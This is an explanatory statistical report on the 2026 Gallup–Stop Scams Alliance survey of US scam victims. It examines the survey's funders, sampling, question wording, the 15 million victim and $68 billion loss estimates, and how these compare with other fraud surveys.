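# The 2026 Gallup–Stop Scams Alliance survey: US scam victims, losses and the share involving AI or deepfakes

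## Who ran the survey, whom it asked and what it counted as a scam

On 30 June 2026 the polling company Gallup and the nonprofit Stop Scams Alliance published a national survey of how many people in the United States lose money to scams, how much they lose, and how the scams work. The full report, Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), draws on answers from 5,173 adults. From those answers Gallup estimated that about 15 million adults lost a total of about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Respondents said that 12% of the scams they described included AI or a deepfake. The survey covered scams of every kind, and AI was one of the possible features it listed, along with fake websites, advance fees and investment offers.

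A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, images or video that makes a person seem to say or do something they did not. The EU AI Act also applies the term to fake objects, places and events that look authentic. Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), a US consumer protection agency, says that a scammer with a cloning program and a short clip of someone's voice, perhaps from a video posted online, can call a grandparent in their grandson's voice, claim to have wrecked the car and ask for money.

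### Who commissioned it and who paid

Gallup, which has been polling for more than 80 years, ran the survey and wrote the report. The Stop Scams Alliance commissioned the work, as its founder and chief executive, Ken Westbrook, said in Gallup's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). Westbrook spent 33 years in US intelligence, at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ken Westbrook*. According to the notes to a podcast interview on Libsyn, he started the Alliance after his mother lost most of her savings to a tech support scam, in which the criminal poses as someone fixing the victim's computer.

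The Stop Scams Alliance campaigns as well as commissioning research. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists goals that include documenting the extent of consumer fraud, raising public awareness of "the crisis" and winning a national strategy against scams. In the same report, Westbrook put the criminals' takings at more than $150 billion a year. The Alliance therefore had reasons to welcome a big number from Gallup. But the survey's $68 billion is less than half of Westbrook's figure, and its 15 million victims are well short of the 21 million that the Alliance had been quoting from a 2023 Gallup poll. These lower figures offer some reassurance that the result wasn't shaped to suit the client. Gallup also published the wording of the main questions and the formula behind the dollar estimate, so outsiders can check both.

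Gallup names twelve funders. Four come from finance: JPMorganChase, Navy Federal Credit Union, the American Bankers Association Foundation and the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the charitable arm of the body that oversees US brokers. AT&T and Somos, which manages the country's toll-free numbers, are telecommunications companies. Meta and Match Group, the owner of Tinder, run platforms on which scammers look for victims, while Feedzai and Netcraft sell protection against fraud and phishing. The other two are Checkr.org and the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body. Gallup states that the insights are its own and do not necessarily represent the views of its partners, funders and supporters.

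That statement is about the conclusions, but more people contributed to the questions. According to M3AAWG (2026), its members discussed what a national scam survey should ask at a meeting in Vancouver in June 2025, and Westbrook said their suggestions helped create the first draft of the questionnaire. On the day of publication, M3AAWG made a stronger claim in *With Scams in America Spiraling, Research Confirms the Urgent Need*, writing that many of its members "designed its underlying survey questions". This probably matters little for the count of victims, because the key question closely follows one that Gallup used in 2023. The group's members are more likely to have shaped the detailed questions about how scammers reach people and which methods they use, including the one about AI.

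Gallup and the Alliance announced the project on 10 December 2025. Their announcement, which Somos, one of the funders, reposted as *Gallup and Stop Scams Alliance to Explore the Scope and Impact* (2025), promised first results in spring 2026. Gallup collected the answers between 8 January and 18 February. M3AAWG expected publication in May, but the first results appeared on 25 June in an Associated Press (AP) story, *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026). The two partners had given the survey exclusively to the AP. The report followed five days later. Gallup's web page *Scams in the United States* describes it as the partners' "first joint study", although the Alliance also takes credit in its annual report for arranging the 2023 poll.

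### How Gallup drew and weighted the sample

The respondents came from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 people who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup says it recruits members only by dialling random landline and mobile numbers or writing to randomly chosen addresses. This random selection makes the panel "probability-based". Members of opt-in panels instead volunteer, often for rewards. In its guidance on opt-in samples, Gallup reports that volunteers are more likely to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions and to give careless or bogus answers. Even a few false yeses can greatly inflate the estimate for something rare, such as losing money to a scam. If 3% of the people who had not lost money to a scam said that they had, a true rate of 6% would come out at nearly 9%.

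Gallup recruits members at random, but only about 10% of the people it approaches typically join, and about 40% of the members invited to a 15-minute survey typically respond (Gallup, 2022). At those rates, roughly four in every hundred people originally approached answer such a survey. Gallup gave no response rate for the scam survey itself. Low rates are normal in modern polling and do not by themselves make a result wrong, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

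Panel members who had given Gallup an email address answered on the web between 9 and 22 January. The rest received a paper questionnaire and had until 18 February to return it. The paper option kept people who are not online in the sample.

Gallup then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education, using targets from the government's Current Population Survey. A respondent's weight is the number of people they count as in the results. If people without a degree made up 60% of adults but only 50% of respondents, for example, each of them would count as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8.

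Weighting probably raises the scam rate a little. Panel members with no more than a high school education, and Black and Hispanic members, drop out of the Gallup Panel more often than others, so the raw sample probably has too few of them. These groups also report more scams. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026), Gallup's article on the results, gives rates of 7% for adults without a bachelor's degree and 4% for those with one, and 9% for Hispanic, 8% for Black and 5% for White adults. The totals are consistent with this. In the raw sample, 472 of 5,173 respondents (9.1%) reported a scam in their household, and Gallup's weighted figure is 10%. Weighting cannot correct for differences within these groups. If people who have recently lost money to a stranger on the phone are warier of surveys than others of the same age, race and schooling, the survey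 will miss some of them.

Weighting also makes the estimates less precise, because when some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer answers. Gallup reports a design effect of 1.4, meaning that weighting makes the sampling variance 1.4 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. Its 5,173 weighted respondents therefore provide about as much information as 3,700 unweighted ones.

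The design effect also explains a small discrepancy between two published margins of error. AP printed a margin of plus or minus 1.4 percentage points for the survey, and Gallup's report gives 1.6. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) sets out the standard formula, which for a result of 50% and a sample of this size gives:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5,173) = 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points

To allow for weighting, the pollster multiplies this by the square root of the design effect:

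1.36 × √1.4 = 1.36 × 1.18 = 1.6 percentage points

So AP most likely printed the margin before adjusting it for the design effect. The design effect and the unadjusted margin are both 1.4 by coincidence. The gap is trivial, but 1.6 is the right number because it includes the design effect. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* says pollsters who leave the design effect out are "claiming more precision than their survey actually warrants".

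The 1.96 in the formula sets the confidence level at 95%. If Gallup repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true value. Pollsters usually quote the margin for a result of 50%, where it is widest, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The margin is narrower for a share as small as 6%. AAPOR also warns that the margin covers only chance differences between samples. It excludes errors caused by question wording, which cannot be quantified.

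### The definition and the six questions

Before asking about scams, Gallup told respondents that a scam happens when someone "is deceived into losing money". It asked them to leave out identity theft, fraudulent credit card charges and card skimming (copying a card with a hidden reader) unless someone had personally deceived or tricked them. A loss therefore counts if a caller posing as the bank talks a cardholder into reading out the card number, but not if a thief buys a stolen number and uses it without tricking the cardholder.

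Separating scams from identity theft is sensible but hard to do in a questionnaire. Identity theft is about as common as scams, with 6% of adults telling Gallup that they had experienced it in 2025. A respondent who read the definition quickly could easily have reported one as the other, and each such mistake would have changed the count of victims.

Gallup prints six of its questions as Q1 to Q6, with the caution that they are excerpts and do not show the exact order of the questionnaire. The first three are about the respondent's whole adult life:

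- **Q1** is whether a scammer has ever deceived a family member outside the household into losing money. 44% said yes.
- **Q2** is the same question about someone in the household.
- **Q3** is the same question about the respondent, with a space for the number of times. 24% said that it had happened to them, and 10% that it had happened more than once.

The 2025 figures are based on question Q4, which covers the respondent and everyone else in the household together, from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Q4 is broader than the preceding definition, which requires a loss of money. Respondents could also answer yes to Q4 if a scammer had deceived someone into "providing access to a financial account".

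The extra phrase also appeared in Gallup's *Scams* (2023), the poll behind the figure of 21 million, in which Gallup asked whether a scammer had tricked the respondent or a household member into sending money or providing access to an account. Keeping the phrase preserves continuity with the older poll, but it also covers people who lost nothing, such as someone who handed over a bank password and changed it before the thief could use it. Gallup says in an endnote that it excluded respondents who reported a scam and then said that no money was lost. The endnote is attached to the figure for other household members, but Gallup also describes all 472 respondents who reported a scam as having been "scammed out of money" or having a household member who was, so it presumably applied the same rule throughout.

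Respondents who answered yes to Q4 then read an instruction to answer the questions that followed about only the most costly scam if their household had experienced more than one in 2025. Their later answers therefore cover one scam per household.

In Q5, respondents say whether the victim, defined as "the primary individual who interacted with the scammer or scam", was "Myself" or "Another person in my household". The second answer is easy to misread because respondents are told to describe the costliest scam. If a woman lost $200 to a fake online shop in the same year that her husband lost $3,000 to a fake investment, she has to describe his scam and answer "Another person in my household", so the survey does not record her own loss. Malek Ash describes the people who gave that answer as saying that they themselves "were not scammed", but the answer shows only that the household's costliest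 scam happened to somebody else.

In Q6, Gallup asked victims how much money they originally lost, including any they later got back. A person whose bank refunded everything therefore still counts as a victim, with the full loss recorded.

### From 5,173 respondents to two groups of victims

After Q4 and the exclusion of cases without a loss, 472 of the 5,173 respondents remained, each with one scam to describe. Gallup gives a margin of error of 5.2 points for results based on this group, more than three times the margin for the whole sample. (The formula for a simple random sample gives 4.5 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.3.) Q5 separates respondents who were themselves the victim from those who lived with the victim. After weighting, the first group makes up 5.8% of all adults, which Gallup rounds to 6%, and the second makes up another 4%. Gallup does not give the number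 of respondents in the first group, but the percentages suggest between 270 and 300.

The three headline figures are not all based on the same group, so this report distinguishes personal victims from reported scams. A personal victim is a respondent who said they were personally scammed in 2025. A reported scam is any 2025 scam that a respondent described to Gallup, whether it happened to them or to someone else in the household.

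| Figure | Basis | Respondents behind it |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 million victims | Personal victims | 5.8% of the weighted sample of 5,173 |
| About $68 billion lost | Personal victims | The same 5.8%, with the losses they gave in Q6 |
| 12% involving AI or a deepfake | Reported scams | The 472 who described a scam |

Gallup made the split because it wanted to scale the first two figures up to the population of individual adults, not households. If those figures had included scams on other household members, scams in large households would have had more chances to be counted than scams on people living alone, because any adult in the home might be on the panel and report them. Gallup accepted that imbalance when describing what scams are like because it wanted more cases. As a result, about four in ten of the reported scams were described by someone other than the victim. A respondent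 may know that their father lost $2,000 over the phone but have little idea whether the voice on the line was real.

Gallup reports a median loss of $500 per reported scam, the middle value when losses are ranked by size, and a mean, or average, of $5,578. A few very large losses can raise the mean far above the median. The $68 billion estimate uses a mean of $4,371, which is lower because it excludes scams that happened to other members of the household.

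Alongside the survey, Gallup held in-depth interviews with 20 people who had lost money to a scam in 2025 or who lived with someone who had. One woman had posted that two of her cats were missing, and paid more than $780 for surgery at a veterinary clinic that did not exist. Another sent $60 to a friend whose social media account a scammer had taken over. Gallup did not use the interviews in its estimates or independently verify what victims told it. None of the excerpts in the report mentions AI. In one, a man running a payroll changed an employee's bank details because of a fake email. The survey's definition is unclear on such cases, because Q4 and Q6 do not separate a household's own money from that of a family business.

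The figures leave out some victims. Anyone who never realised that they had been deceived, for example by a fake charity, would truthfully answer no to Q4. Others will have forgotten a small loss or preferred not to mention it. Respondents were told to describe only the costliest scam in their household, so any others are not counted, which is one reason Gallup calls its dollar figure a minimum. The panel includes English and Spanish speakers, so adults who speak neither language are missing too. Gallup surveyed only adults, and its estimates of victims and losses exclude anyone under 18. But "another person in my household" can be a child, so a teenager's loss may count towards the 12% for AI but not towards the 15 million.

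## How 5.8 percent of respondents became 15 million victims

To turn the 5.8% of respondents who were personal victims into a number of people, Gallup multiplied that share by the number of US adults, which it took from the Current Population Survey:

0.058 × 267,241,508 = 15.5 million

But Gallup printed 15.1 million, which is 5.65% of the same population. Rounding can't explain the difference, because any share that rounds to 5.8% gives at least 15.4 million. Gallup gives no reason for the gap. It may have used an older population figure for the printed number (5.8% of 260 million is 15.1 million), but that is a guess. Its dollar estimate uses the full 5.8%.

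The missing 400,000 people matter less than sampling error. Gallup gives no margin of error for the 5.8%, but its sample size and design effect are enough to calculate one:

1.96 × √(1.4 × 0.058 × 0.942 ÷ 5,173) = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.0% to 6.6% of adults, or 13.5 to 17.5 million people. The interval is calculated from Gallup's figures, but Gallup did not publish it. It assumes that the design effect for the whole sample also applies to this question.

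### Who reported a scam

Hispanic and Black adults, people without a bachelor's degree and people with lower incomes reported more scams than others. Gallup describes these differences as statistically significant but calls demographics "generally a poor predictor" of who was a victim. Even among Hispanic adults, 91 in 100 did not report losing money to a scam in 2025, so knowing someone's ethnicity helps very little in predicting whether they were a victim.

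Age made no difference to the rate, although older people get more scam attempts. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) presents a February 2026 poll of 1,133 adults by the AP and the research organisation NORC. About 7 in 10 people aged 60 or over said a suspected scammer contacts them at least once a day, compared with about 4 in 10 of those under 30, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). Either older people fall for a smaller share of the attempts, or they are less willing to admit being scammed.

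The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with between 7% and 9% of every age group reporting fraud that did not involve a credit card. Older victims did lose more, with a median loss of $800 for people aged 60 and over and $400 for those under 45. Credit card fraud was more common among older people, rising from 9% of adults under 30 to 22% of those aged 60 and over. A survey that combines card fraud with scams will therefore make older people look more likely to be victims.

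Gallup's lifetime figures, 24% scammed at least once and 10% more than once, are hard to reconcile with 5.8% in a single year. If every adult had a 5.8% risk each year, regardless of past scams, 26% would have lost money after only five years (1 − 0.942⁵ = 0.26), and most adults have been adults for much longer than that. A rise in scams, or repeated scams against the same people, may partly explain the mismatch. But it would also appear if respondents forgot old scams, which would lower the lifetime figure, or mistakenly placed older scams in 2025, which would raise the yearly one.

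### Errors that the margin of error leaves out

Some fraud victims don't report it in surveys. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, cites studies of known victims in which as many as 70% failed to report certain types of fraud when questioned. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, a study of people whom US postal inspectors had identified as victims of mail fraud, mentions guilt, shame and poor recall as possible reasons. Gallup's respondents answered on a screen or on paper, which probably made embarrassing answers easier to give than in an interview. If 30% of victims still kept quiet or forgot, and nobody else answered wrongly, the true number would be about 22 million.

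Counting only one scam per household leaves out a few more victims. If 5.8% of the adults who described a scam against someone else in their household had also lost a smaller sum to a scam themselves, the total would rise by about 600,000 people.

Other mistakes push the count up. One is telescoping, in which people report an event from outside the period a question covers, typically because it feels more recent than it was. Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, warns that telescoping may have affected a fraud survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the statistical agency of the US Justice Department. In its main crime survey, the BJS interviews the same people several times and can exclude incidents they have already reported. Gallup asked only once, so it couldn't do this. It did give exact dates, and online respondents answered in January, which should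 have helped. But people could easily misremember a scam from November 2024 as having happened in 2025. If respondents in effect reported 14 months of scams as 12, the true rate would be 5.0%.

False positives, people who answer yes although no scammer took their money, can also inflate the count. About 252 million adults did not report a personal scam. If 1% of non-victims wrongly said yes, they would add about 2.5 million people to the count, or one in six of Gallup's victims. This error would cancel out only if one in six real victims answered no.

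An error rate of 1% is plausible. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) describes how the research institute RTI tested the BJS fraud questions in about 340 interviews before the survey began. In the early rounds, many people said yes because of ordinary disappointments, such as a legitimate investment that lost money, a loan that a relative had spent on something else, or fast food that did not look like the picture. RTI and the BJS reworded the questions until such answers became less common. Gallup excluded people who had lost nothing, which also gave it some protection, but someone who had lost money on a legitimate investment could still be counted as a victim.

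The subject of a questionnaire can also change the answers. Beals, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *How Does Survey Context Impact Self-reported Fraud Victimization?*, report an experiment in which they randomly gave 3,000 adults one of three versions of a survey. All three contained the same questions about fraud, covering 20 specific types and anything else the respondent could think of. Only the lead-in differed:

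- In the crime version, the title was "Crime and Fraud in the United States", and respondents first answered six questions about crimes such as robbery, assault and break-ins.
- In the consumer version, they first answered six questions about experiences such as buying from a telemarketer or going to a free-lunch seminar.
- In the neutral version, the title was "Fraud in the United States", and the fraud questions came without any such lead-in.

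According to Beals, 24% of people given the crime version reported a fraud in the past year, compared with 27% for the consumer version and 28% for the neutral one. The gap between the crime and neutral versions is statistically significant. Beals suggests that thinking about burglary and assault led people to count only the most serious frauds. These rates are far above Gallup's, partly because the researchers did not specify that the victim had to lose money. The participants were also volunteers who took surveys for rewards, so the differences between versions are more informative than the rates.

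Beals estimated that the crime lead-in cut reporting from 42% to 29% among people aged 25 to 34 and from 22% to 12% among those aged 65 and over, but left it at 26% for those in between. Among Black respondents, it raised reporting from 26% to 33%. A survey's framing can therefore create or hide differences between ages and races. Gallup told respondents that it wanted to determine how often people in the United States are scammed, which is closest to the neutral version. A crime framing is therefore unlikely to explain the higher rate Gallup found among Black adults, although Gallup has not published the full order of its questions.

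Gallup's 2023 poll about crime found that 8% of adults had personally fallen for a scam in the past year and that 15% lived in a household where someone had. The figures for 2025 are 6% and 10%. Framing doesn't explain this drop either, because the experiment suggests that the crime setting should have made the 2023 figures lower. The drop may be real, but the 2026 survey's instruction to leave out most identity theft and card fraud could also have caused it.

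### Why other surveys find anything from 1% to 33%

Several recent surveys found rates about three times Gallup's, but most of them cover a longer period. In the AP-NORC poll, 17% of adults said that someone had scammed them into giving away money, and 24% into giving away personal information. The published results don't specify a time period. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 4,682 adults in March and April 2026 and found that 17% had lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack, including 7% who got it back. The median loss among the 17% was $235. Consumer Reports doesn't specify a period either, but it first asked which scam attempts people had "ever personally encountered", so this is probably a lifetime rate too. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 9,397 adults in April 2025 and found that about one in five had lost money to an online scam or attack.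 All these results should be compared with Gallup's lifetime figure of 24%, and they are reasonably close to it.

The highest yearly rate comes from the Understanding America Study, a survey panel run by the University of Southern California. *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), a report for the Aspen Institute, uses answers that 3,812 adults gave between December 2024 and January 2025. Bera reports that 33% of adults, or 87.5 million people, experienced a fraud or scam in the previous 12 months. The question covered situations where "someone takes or tries to take your money", either without permission or through deception. A deleted phishing text could count, and so could a stolen card number if the bank refunded the charges. Bera says in an endnote that the 33% includes people who lost nothing.

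The loss figures in the same report suggest a much smaller group. Bera puts victims' unrecovered losses at $42.7 billion or more, with an average loss of nearly $2,400. Dividing the total by the average gives about 18 million people, or roughly 7% of adults. That is close to Gallup's 5.8%, although Bera's figure includes thefts in which nobody tricked the victim.

The Federal Reserve's October 2025 survey also comes near Gallup's result after a similar adjustment. It found that 20% of adults had experienced financial fraud in the previous 12 months. Most of this was credit card fraud, but 8% of adults reported another type. Of that 8%, 65% had lost money, or about 5% of all adults. The Fed estimates that these people lost $100 billion and recovered $44 billion of it. Their median loss before recoveries was $500, the same as in Gallup's survey. The match is encouraging but partly coincidental,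 because the two groups of victims only partly overlap. The Fed's 5% includes people whose debit card numbers were stolen without any deception and leaves out people who paid a fake shop by credit card.

Some surveys ask about a list of specific situations and get higher rates. For AARP's *Fraud Victim Susceptibility Study*, the organisation for older Americans described 26 scams to people and called them only "scenarios that are seen in the marketplace". It classed anyone who had spent money as a result as having lost money to a scam. AARP reports this as one in six people, or 33 million, though 33 million is nearer one in eight adults. The FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Fraud* (2026) gives a similar rate of 14%. (Its respondents' average guess for the share of adults who lose money to fraud each year was 46%.)

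A list helps people remember scams and picks up victims who never thought of their experience as a scam. It also gives everyone more chances to say yes by mistake. With 26 items and an error rate of 0.5% on each, about 12% of people who had never been scammed would report at least one scam, assuming the errors were independent.

| Survey | Period | What counts | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
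| Morgan (BJS) | 12 months, 2016–17 | Money lost to one of seven types of fraud and not recovered | 1.25% |
| Federal Reserve | 12 months to October 2025 | Money lost to fraud not involving a credit card, with or without deception | About 5% |
| Gallup | 2025 | Money lost by being deceived, even if later recovered | 5.8% |
| AARP | Past year | Money spent in one of 26 scenarios | About 13% |
| Bera | 12 months to winter 2024–25 | Someone took or tried to take money | 33% |
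| AP-NORC | None stated | Scammed into giving away money | 17% |
| Consumer Reports | Probably lifetime | Money lost to a digital scam or cyberattack, even if later recovered | 17% |
| Gallup | Adult lifetime | Money lost by being deceived | 24% |

The BJS result is the hardest to reconcile with Gallup's. About 51,200 adults answered the BJS survey's fraud questions in late 2017, and Morgan reports that 1.25% of adults, or 3.0 million people, had lost money to fraud in the previous 12 months. Their losses totaled $3.2 billion, with a mean of $1,090 and a median of $200. The sample was ten times the size of Gallup's and the confidence interval is narrow, from 1.13% to 1.36%, so chance can't explain the difference.

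The stricter rule on refunds can't explain the gap either. Morgan also reports rates under four other definitions, and the loosest, which includes people who got their money back, gives only 1.60%. Framing probably played a part, because the BJS asked these questions at the end of an interview about crime. But in the experiment by Beals and colleagues, the crime version lowered reporting by only about a seventh, while Gallup's rate is more than three times 1.60%. Scams may also have become much more common between 2017 and 2025.

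The BJS had expected a rate of about 12%. Langton and colleagues compared its survey with 14 other sources to find out why the result was so much lower. Some of the variation came from whether surveys counted identity theft. The Crime Survey for England and Wales gives a rate of 6.4% with identity theft and 1.5% without it. Whether people answered by phone or in person made no significant difference to the BJS figures. Some of the narrowest surveys had the highest rates. A Microsoft survey in 11 countries found that 21% of people had fallen for tech support scams alone, while the BJS found 1.25% for seven kinds of fraud together. Differences in coverage can't explain that gap, so the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents must matter a great deal.

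Some of the higher rates probably include people who were never defrauded. Langton and colleagues point to a 2011 FTC survey, which found that 10.8% of adults had been victims of fraud in a year. The FTC asked, among other things, whether people had paid for a business opportunity and then earned less than half of what they had been led to expect. Someone whose honest but badly run franchise failed could say yes. The BJS counted such a loss only if the seller had tricked or lied to the buyer. But the BJS questions may have been so narrow or vague that real victims did not recognise their own experience in them, and Langton and colleagues could not determine which error was larger.

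False positives alone are unlikely to explain the gap between Gallup and the BJS. To lift a true rate of 1.6% to 5.8%, more than 4% of non-victims would have had to say yes by mistake, then name themselves as the victim and enter a sum of money. Westat's *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements* (2026), which the BJS funded, recommends changing some of the bureau's fraud questions and adding new ones.

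## How victims' reported losses became $68 billion

Gallup estimated total losses by multiplying the share of adults who were personal victims by the number of US adults and by the mean sum that personal victims said they had lost:

0.058 × 267,241,508 × $4,371 = $67.8 billion

The first two numbers give 15.5 million victims. With the 15.1 million that Gallup published, the total would have been $66 billion. Malek Ash also expresses the $68 billion as $186 million a day.

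The mean loss is by far the least certain of the three numbers. The population figure is close to exact, and sampling error could plausibly move the 5.8% by about an eighth of its value in either direction. But the mean comes from about 300 unverified answers, and a handful of large losses can change it a lot.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the typical loss

Gallup's mean loss is $5,578 for all reported scams but $4,371 for personal victims alone, which implies an average of about $7,300 for scams on other household members. The gap may arise because people hear about a husband's or mother's large losses but not the small ones, which are easier to keep quiet. Chance could also explain the gap, because both means are very imprecise.

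The higher mean would have produced a total of $86 billion. Gallup was consistent in using the lower mean, because the 5.8% counts only personal victims and the lower mean covers the same people.

Most victims lost far less than either mean. The median was $500, but Malek Ash reports that 56% of scams cost $500 or less, probably because many people gave exactly that answer. Half of the victims lost between $125 and $2,000, which leaves a quarter below that range and a quarter above it. These figures limit how much the cheaper scams can have contributed. Even if everyone in the bottom three-quarters had lost the most that their band allows, together they would account for only $566 of the $5,578 mean:

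0.25 × $125 + 0.31 × $500 + 0.19 × $2,000 = $566

The costliest quarter of scams therefore made up roughly 90% of the money, or more.

### The bootstrap and the range of $33 billion to $114 billion

Gallup estimated how much the mean loss might vary with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the answers already collected. The usual formula for a margin of error gives a range that extends equally far above and below the result, which suits a percentage in a large sample but works badly for the mean of a few hundred very uneven losses.

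Suppose a survey found only five victims, who had lost $100, $200, $500, $700 and $8,500. Their mean loss is $2,000. A bootstrap would go as follows:

1. Draw five losses at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. The same loss can come up several times or not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the new sample. A draw of $100, $200, $200, $500 and $700 gives $340, while $100, $500, $700, $8,500 and $8,500 gives $3,660.
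3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the means from lowest to highest.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

For these five losses, the interval runs from $220 to $5,280. It extends further above the mean than below it because each new sample's mean depends almost entirely on how often the $8,500 loss is drawn. About a third of the new samples don't include that loss, and their means never exceed $700.

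Gallup's interval for personal victims' mean loss is lopsided in the same way, from $2,055 to $7,725. Its interval for the total is $33 billion to $114 billion, so the survey answers are compatible with a total anywhere from about half the headline figure to about two-thirds above it.

Multiplying the ends of the interval for the mean loss by 15.5 million victims gives a range of $32 billion to $120 billion. Gallup's published interval for the total is slightly narrower, although it should be wider because the number of victims is also uncertain. Gallup does not say how it calculated the interval. The discrepancy matters little, because the uncertainty in the mean is so much larger that allowing for the uncertainty in the 5.8% would widen the range by only a few per cent.

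A more serious limit is that the bootstrap can only reuse losses that respondents reported. If no respondent reported losing $1 million, none of the new samples will contain a $1 million loss, however many people in the country lost that much. The upper end of the interval may therefore be too low.

### How much one answer can add

Gallup surveyed one person for every 51,700 adults, so each dollar reported by a personal victim with an average survey weight adds about $51,700 to the national total. At that weight, a reported loss of $19,400 adds $1 billion, and a loss of $500,000 would add $26 billion. The $68 billion estimate comes from about 300 people who reported losing a total of about $1.3 million.

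Gallup says the costlier scams "reached into the tens of thousands of dollars", but it does not publish the largest reported losses or say whether it capped or otherwise trimmed extreme answers.

The width of the confidence interval suggests, though, that at least one person's answer probably accounts for more than a tenth of the $68 billion. The mean and its uncertainty would be about the same as Gallup's if nine people had each lost $148,000 and the other 291 had lost nothing. Real losses are not split so evenly, so at least one person probably contributed more than $148,000 of the $1.3 million, through either a larger loss or a large weight. (A $50,000 loss counts as $150,000 if the respondent has a weight of 3.)

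In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley criticized estimates of this kind and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". They gave an example very close to Gallup's case in the New York Times, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012): if a survey of 5,000 people represents a population of 200 million, every dollar claimed becomes $40,000.

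They argue, in part, that a representative sample of people does not give a representative sample of losses, and they use American wealth to show why. The richest 1% and the poorest 90% each own about a third of it, so a random survey of 1,000 households would estimate the richest group's share from about ten answers and the poorest group's from about 900. Scam losses are even harder to estimate, because most respondents have none to report.

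Errors also tend to push the total up. Nobody can lose less than nothing, but there is no limit to how much a person can exaggerate. A victim in Gallup's survey who wrote $50,000 for a $5,000 loss would add $2.3 billion to the total, while one who wrote $500 would take away only $0.2 billion. Florêncio and Herley cite two cases in which such errors came to light:

- In the Federal Reserve's 1983 survey of household finances, a single wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10%, to the estimate of US household wealth.
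- In its 2006 survey of identity theft, the FTC discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. One respondent had apparently claimed $999,999 for stolen intellectual property.

The "sex" in their title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages have to match. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers, and it almost disappears among the 90% of people who report fewer than 20 partners. Loss surveys have no second group of respondents to check victims' answers against.

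Florêncio and Herley suggest using the ratio of the mean to the median as a warning sign. The ratio is about 4.1 for US household wealth, and the Federal Reserve handles this by adding a separate sample of very rich households. Florêncio and Herley argue that at higher ratios a survey would need an impractically large sample. The table compares Gallup's ratio with that of the BJS fraud survey and three that they discuss, from the FTC, the research company Gartner and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

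| Losses | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft (FTC survey, 2006) | $1,876 | $500 | 3.8 |
| Phishing (Gartner survey, 2007) | $857 | $200 | 4.3 |
| Fraud (Morgan, 2017) | $1,090 | $200 | 5.5 |
| Complaints to IC3 that reached law enforcement | $5,580 | $575 | 9.7 |
| All reported scams (Gallup, 2025) | $5,578 | $500 | 11.2 |

By this test, Gallup's mean is the least reliable in the table. Gallup did avoid some of the faults that Florêncio and Herley describe. They would discard any survey published without its method or a measure of how concentrated the losses are, and Gallup published its formula, the median and a confidence interval. But the interval accounts only for chance differences between samples and would not correct for an invented loss of $100,000.

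### What later researchers did about extreme answers

Later researchers still used surveys but tried to make them more reliable. Riek, Böhme and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime*, surveyed 6,394 internet users in six European countries and recruited extra victims, bringing the number of victims to 1,242. They estimated the chance of losing money separately from the size of the loss, then fitted a smooth curve to the losses so that no single answer could dominate.

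Scam victims who lost money reported a mean loss of €1,078 and a median of €176. A single answer of €30,000 caused much of the difference. The curve fitted to the losses had a mean of €783 and a median of €198, and Riek and colleagues preferred the median. They multiplied it by 45%, the share of scam victims who had lost any money, to get an expected loss of €89 per victim.

The same median-based approach would cut Gallup's total to about $8 billion, or 15.5 million victims at $500 each. One respondent's lie would barely change that figure, but it would leave out most of the money, because the few very large losses are real and belong in a total. Riek and colleagues urge great caution in scaling up their median-based figures, and they did not calculate a single national or European total.

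Their fitted curve is more useful for checking Gallup's mean. It is a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Gallup's published figures match that pattern well, since $125 is a quarter of the $500 median and $2,000 is four times the median. The spread of the logarithms follows from those two amounts:

ln(2,000 ÷ 125) ÷ 1.349 = 2.055

(In a bell curve, the middle half of the values spans 1.349 standard deviations.) The mean of the curve is then:

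$500 × e^(2.055² ÷ 2) = $4,130

This is close to Gallup's mean of $4,371, even though the calculation leaves out the extreme answers. Multiplied by 15.5 million victims, it would give a total of $64 billion. The mean could therefore be in the thousands without a few extreme answers raising it.

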